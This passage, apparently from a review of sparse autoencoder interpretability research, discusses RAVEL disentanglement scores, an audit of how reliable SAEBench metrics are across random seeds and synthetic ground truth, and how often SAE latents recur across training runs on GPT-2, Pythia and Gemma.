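For example, they run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and copy part of Tokyo's representation into Paris. If that part represents the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is

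$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where Cause is how often the intended attribute changes and Iso is how often the others stay the same. As with the frozen SAEs' causal editing scores, an edit that changes nothing gets about 0.5. Copying everything also scores about 0.5, because it changes the intended attribute and the others alike, so researchers need to report the two parts separately.

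Some attributes may be impossible to separate. A city's country determines its continent, so changing the country but not the continent may conflict with how the model stores the facts. Huang and colleagues also warn that an SAE's reconstruction error makes it less faithful to the model. A useful control is to pass Paris through the SAE without copying anything from Tokyo.

In the SAEBench version, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask to select which latents to copy. A good score shows that some group of latents carries the attribute separately, but the group is found by training on the task, without using the latents' names. Testing the claim that one named latent carries the continent requires editing that latent alone.

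### A "keys" latent and the limits of accuracy

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that could explain GPT-2 small's mistakes on the indirect object task. The model answered 79.7% of 300 prompts correctly. Of the 24,576 latents at layer 8, latent 17,491 correlated most strongly with failure. Its mean activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its published description was about cryptographic keys.

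The latent fired almost only when the sentence's object was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with this object, but on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the latent at every position lowered accuracy on the 45 prompts from three correct answers to two (6.7% to 4.4%). This does not support the explanation that a computing sense of "keys" disrupted the choice of name.

Two further checks weakened the explanation. A classifier on the raw activations predicted failure with an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.839 for the latent alone. When the researchers repeated the audit with five sets of random prompts, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but this latent ranked first in only one of the five.

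Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the ablation rules out the simplest causal account. They leave open whether several latents share the effect, the disruption happens in an earlier layer, or the latent accompanies the disruption without causing it. A shared effect is plausible because the ten latents most associated with failure had nearly equal effect sizes.

Accuracy is a coarse measure for this test because it changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Makelov and colleagues instead use the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name, which averaged about 3.3 on their prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the other. If an ablation lowered the difference to 1, the right name would be only about 2.7 times as probable, but the model would still answer correctly. Removing the "keys" latent could also raise the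 difference from −3 to −0.5 without correcting any answers. The accuracy result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial partial effect.

The logit difference between the two names can also be large when accuracy is low. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" is marked wrong even if it gives Mary, the right name, a much higher logit than John. Reporting accuracy, the logit difference and the model's most likely token would distinguish confusion between the names from a preference for another kind of sentence.

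### Which causal result supports which claim

| Result, compared with its controls | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a latent lowers the expected logit and leaves unrelated outputs alone | The output depends on this latent's direction in these texts | Whether the name is too broad or too narrow |
| Removing a latent has no measurable effect | The measured output doesn't depend much on this latent alone | Whether other latents supply the same information |
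| Steering a latent produces the expected output | The direction can cause the behaviour | Whether its ordinary activations do |
| An edit with latents chosen by name changes only the intended attribute | The named latents carry that attribute separately | Whether they do so in other kinds of text |
| An edit with latents chosen for their effect changes only the intended attribute | Some group of latents carries it separately | Whether any single latent has the right name |
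| Erasing all linearly readable information does far more damage than erasing random directions | The model needs what those directions carry | Which latents carry it, and whether a correlated property matters instead |

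## Whether a benchmark gives the same answer twice

Researchers often use benchmark scores to choose which SAE to study. A paper might report that a new design scores 0.02 higher than an old one on probing. That gap is evidence that the new design is better only if it would appear again in a second run and the score rises when latents get better.

### Six scores for a whole SAE

David Chanin, who also helped build SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in May 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Four of them average tests that earlier sections described:

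- Default sparse probing averages the accuracy of k-sparse probes over five datasets.
- Sae-probes does the same over the 113 datasets from the Kantamneni study, and tunes each probe's penalty on its weights by cross-validation.
- Auto-interpretation averages the description scores of 1,000 random latents.
- RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone.

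The other two come from SHIFT, the method that removed gender from a classifier of professions. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) replaces the human judge with an automatic rule. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

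where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the classifier trained on misleading data, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is that of a classifier trained on clean data. By this formula, the human choices in the Pythia-70M experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs no misleading data, trains one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions, and removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.05, the score is 0.25.

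### The smallest gap that counts

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is reseed noise. The seed affects things like which texts and latents are sampled. The main SAE has about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin repeated the runs on three other SAEs, including one with about 32,000 latents on layer 6 of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

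| Metric | Gemma-2-2B: mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap | GPT-2 small: mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.700 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Default probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.822 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.690 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.724 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
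| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | – | – | – |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.222 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.024 |

The smallest reliable gap, or minimum reliable difference, applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. Both scores contain noise, so if one score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, and the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for that uncertainty. At the usual 95% level, the gap has to exceed

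$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \times \sqrt{2}\, s = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

The GPT-2 column applies this formula to Chanin's rounded standard deviations, so its gaps are approximate.

A lead of 0.02 on default probing is therefore inconclusive at $k=1$, where the threshold is 0.035, but reliable at $k=5$, where it is 0.012. The one-latent version comes closest to testing a feature claim, but it is noisier than the $k=5$ version. For SCR with 500 latents on GPT-2 small, the threshold is larger than the score.

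Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs each, it becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The audit gives these multiples as roughly 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from its own formula. In the example above, at $k=1$, three runs give a threshold of about 0.020, so a lead of 0.02 is still borderline. The audit's multiple would give 0.014 and make that lead look secure. Five runs lower the threshold to 0.013.

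An average can also vary less between runs than the scores it combines. RAVEL's combined score varied by 0.001, but the two scores it averages varied by 0.019 and 0.018. Runs in which edits changed the intended fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more often, so these differences largely cancelled in the average.

These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation. Comparing two SAE designs, rather than two particular SAEs, also requires training each design several times.

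### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. As one check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout training. Reconstruction, probing and auto-interpretation scores improved. TPP improved when the test removed ten or fewer latents, but worsened on all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR also worsened at 50 or more, and at its standard setting of ten it worsened on the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

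Chanin takes such a decline as a sign that a metric responds to something other than quality. That is plausible but not certain, because training can make some latents worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B had significantly more feature absorption than matching SAEs trained on 5 million. An accurate measure of how cleanly latents separate concepts might fall in that case.

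Probing scores don't always rise with more data either. In the same study, one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, a model well above the small range, scored 0.738 on one-latent probing after 5 million tokens and 0.646 after 500 million. A falling score may indicate a problem with the metric or the SAE, and determining which requires data with known features.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers mostly compare designs that differ in one setting. Chanin imitated this with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which differed only in how many nested sub-dictionaries each training step used. Three training runs of each version and several checkpoints of each run made it possible to split the variance of every score into three parts:

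$$\text{design share} = \frac{V_{\text{design}}}{V_{\text{design}} + V_{\text{training seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, the design's share of the variance exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of 34 scores had a design share above 20%. Four were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The others were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL's combined score. For default probing at $k=1$, the design accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%, so which design appeared best depended mostly on the seed.

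Reconstruction error separated the four versions, but nobody knows whether their latents differ in quality, so a metric that finds no difference may be right. Either way, one run of most of these metrics can't justify choosing one version over another.

### Checking the scores against known features

To test whether the metrics track SAE quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where GT-MCC measures how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones. Chanin built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR and used them to score 35 trained SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin then calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and GT-MCC. The correlation is 1 if both rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

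The test also uses the 12,288 least frequent features as a negative control. Chanin assumes that each SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and does not track the rest. A benchmark should not credit an SAE for a concept it has no latent for, so scores on the control features should not rise with the SAE's quality.

| Score | Features tested | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
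|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | Tracked | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | Not tracked | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | Tracked | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | Not tracked | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | Tracked | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP tracks quality more closely on features the SAEs lack than on features they have, although it should do the opposite. SCR tracks quality well when it removes few latents, but ranks better SAEs lower when it removes many. Even at ten latents, it scored a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is much stronger evidence against SCR than the decline in its scores during training, because here the correct ranking is known. Chanin could not run the negative control on SCR because the untracked features fired too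 rarely.

Probing passes the control on this dataset but not on every variant of it. When Chanin made all features fire 1.5 times as often, the correlation on untracked features rose to 0.73. Apparently, a probe can detect a missing feature through latents for features that often occur with it, so a good probing score for a concept doesn't guarantee that the SAE has a latent for it.

Saturation is another problem. With 16 latents, probes for single tracked features were more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, while GT-MCC, which measures how well an SAE's directions match the true ones, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. High probe accuracy is therefore little evidence that a latent matches a feature. Scores on real text are further from the maximum, but an easy task such as telling French from English could saturate in the same way.

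Probing scores are also a better guide to how closely latents match their features' directions than to whether they fire when those features do. At $k=16$, their correlation with GT-F1, which measures the latter, was −0.22. This is because a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent and so compensate for one that fires too often.

### Why sae-probes did best

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric in the audit. It has very little reseed noise, separates different SAEs well and improves steadily during training. It differs from default probing in using more datasets and a cross-validated penalty. If the errors on different datasets were independent, moving from five to 113 would cut the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The actual reduction was of that order at $k=1$ but much smaller at $k=5$, where the standard deviation fell only from 0.003 to 0.002.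 The audit did not test the two changes separately, so how much each contributes is unclear.

sae-probes is reliable, but it doesn't test an SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction. Scores on sae-probes, default probing and auto-interpretation barely changed, because these metrics use only the encoder. Scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL all fell sharply. The advice to avoid TPP and SCR is sound for ranking trained SAEs, but a benchmark without any metric that depends on the decoder would miss a badly broken one. RAVEL can serve as that metric, though SAEBench's version runs only on Gemma models, so it can't be used on GPT-2 small or Pythia.

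Zhang and Wang note that most whole-SAE scores weight all latents equally, although a few latents contribute much more than the others. Across the SAEs they evaluated, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and the latents that contributed most were harder to interpret than the rest. A score averaged over 1,000 random latents will barely reflect them.

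The audit has limits that matter for small models. Of its three analyses, the one on training uses only Gemma-2-2B, and the one on known quality uses no language model, only one synthetic dataset and three variants, although Chanin states that both rely on Gemma-2-2B alone. The tests on GPT-2 small cover reseed noise but not whether the metrics improve with training or can distinguish between SAEs at that size. The four very different SAEs were each trained once, and the Matryoshka SAEs may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. Auto-interpretation and RAVEL have no synthetic counterpart, so whether they track true quality is untested.

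### How many latents come back

A reliable score for an SAE doesn't mean that its latents are repeatable. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* described its SAE training runs as robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a different conclusion about individual latents. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The comparison had three steps:

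1. Pair the latents of the two SAEs one to one so that the total cosine similarity between their encoder directions is as high as possible.
2. Repeat the pairing with the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of latents were shared. Chance matches would fall well below the threshold, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. In Llama 3 8B, which is far larger than the small models considered here, 30% of latents were shared with a dictionary of 131,000. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier work with ReLU SAEs seemed more reassuring.

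Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from another SAE, only about 1% would be absent from all eight others, so some latents must recur almost every time and others almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split on GPT-2, where a latent had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Their figure is higher, but they used smaller SAEs on a different part of a different model and compared only decoder directions. Training for longer helped, but after 10 billion tokens about 8% of latents still reappeared in almost no other run.

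### Similar scores, different latents

Two SAEs can also agree on benchmarks without agreeing on latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, and counted shared latents by the same rule as Paulo and Belrose:

| Language model and SAE type | Shared at 5 million tokens | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
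| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens differed from the reference by only 0.006 on one-latent probing and 0.003 on auto-interpretation, and neither difference was statistically significant. But fewer than a third of their latents had a close match in the reference. A researcher could replace one SAE with the other, get nearly the same benchmark scores, and find that a latent from an earlier analysis has no close match in the new SAE.

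The two pairings matched a latent to the same partner in 83% of cases for these SAEs, even when the directions were not close. This weaker agreement can be misleading: in one such pair from a ReLU SAE, a latent described as responding to medical topics had a partner described as responding to mathematical expressions and code.

This study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, so the percentages don't measure seed dependence. Two full runs with different seeds would also match incompletely, so 29% should be compared with the match between two such runs rather than with 100%. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents converge as the amount of data grows if, among other conditions, training approaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The results on different seeds give little reason to expect both conditions to hold in practice.

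### Whether an unrepeatable latent can support a feature claim

The case against treating unstable latents as features of the language model is that any direction the model uses to represent a property exists before anyone trains an SAE, so a good method should find it more than once. A latent that appears in one run out of nine looks more like a product of that run than a feature of the model. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

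Unstable, or unrepeatable, latents also tend to matter less. In SAEs on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those fire less often. The descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

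Most feature claims concern one latent in one published SAE. Anyone with that SAE can test whether the latent fires on legal citations, stays off elsewhere and affects the output, regardless of what a second SAE would learn. For example, Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, although its closest counterpart in a second SAE was unrelated.

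A latent that matches a feature can still fail to recur, because a dictionary may be too small to include every feature. Suppose a model had 100,000 features and each SAE learned a random 32,768 of them perfectly. Only 33% of latents would recur in a second SAE, although all of them would be correct. This can't be the whole explanation for Pythia-160M, because only 4% of latents would then remain unique after nine runs, compared with the 35% observed. The rest could be due to a much longer list of rare features, or to features that share a plane or a larger subspace, as in the synthetic test described earlier. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another, so claims about the subspace may be repeatable even when claims about single directions in it are not.

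How much it matters that a latent never recurs depends on the claim. Claims about detection, specificity and use can still be true of that latent, provided that the tests use new texts and suitable controls. But the claim that the model represents the latent's direction loses much of its support, because recurrence is one of the few checks available when the true features are unknown.

Retraining an SAE a few times is practical for a model the size of GPT-2 small, and how often a latent recurs belongs with its other scores. "This latent detects legal citations, and a close match appeared in one of eight retrained SAEs" is a narrower claim than "the model has a legal-citation feature", and each part can be checked. To build a dictionary whose latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The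 resulting SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one.
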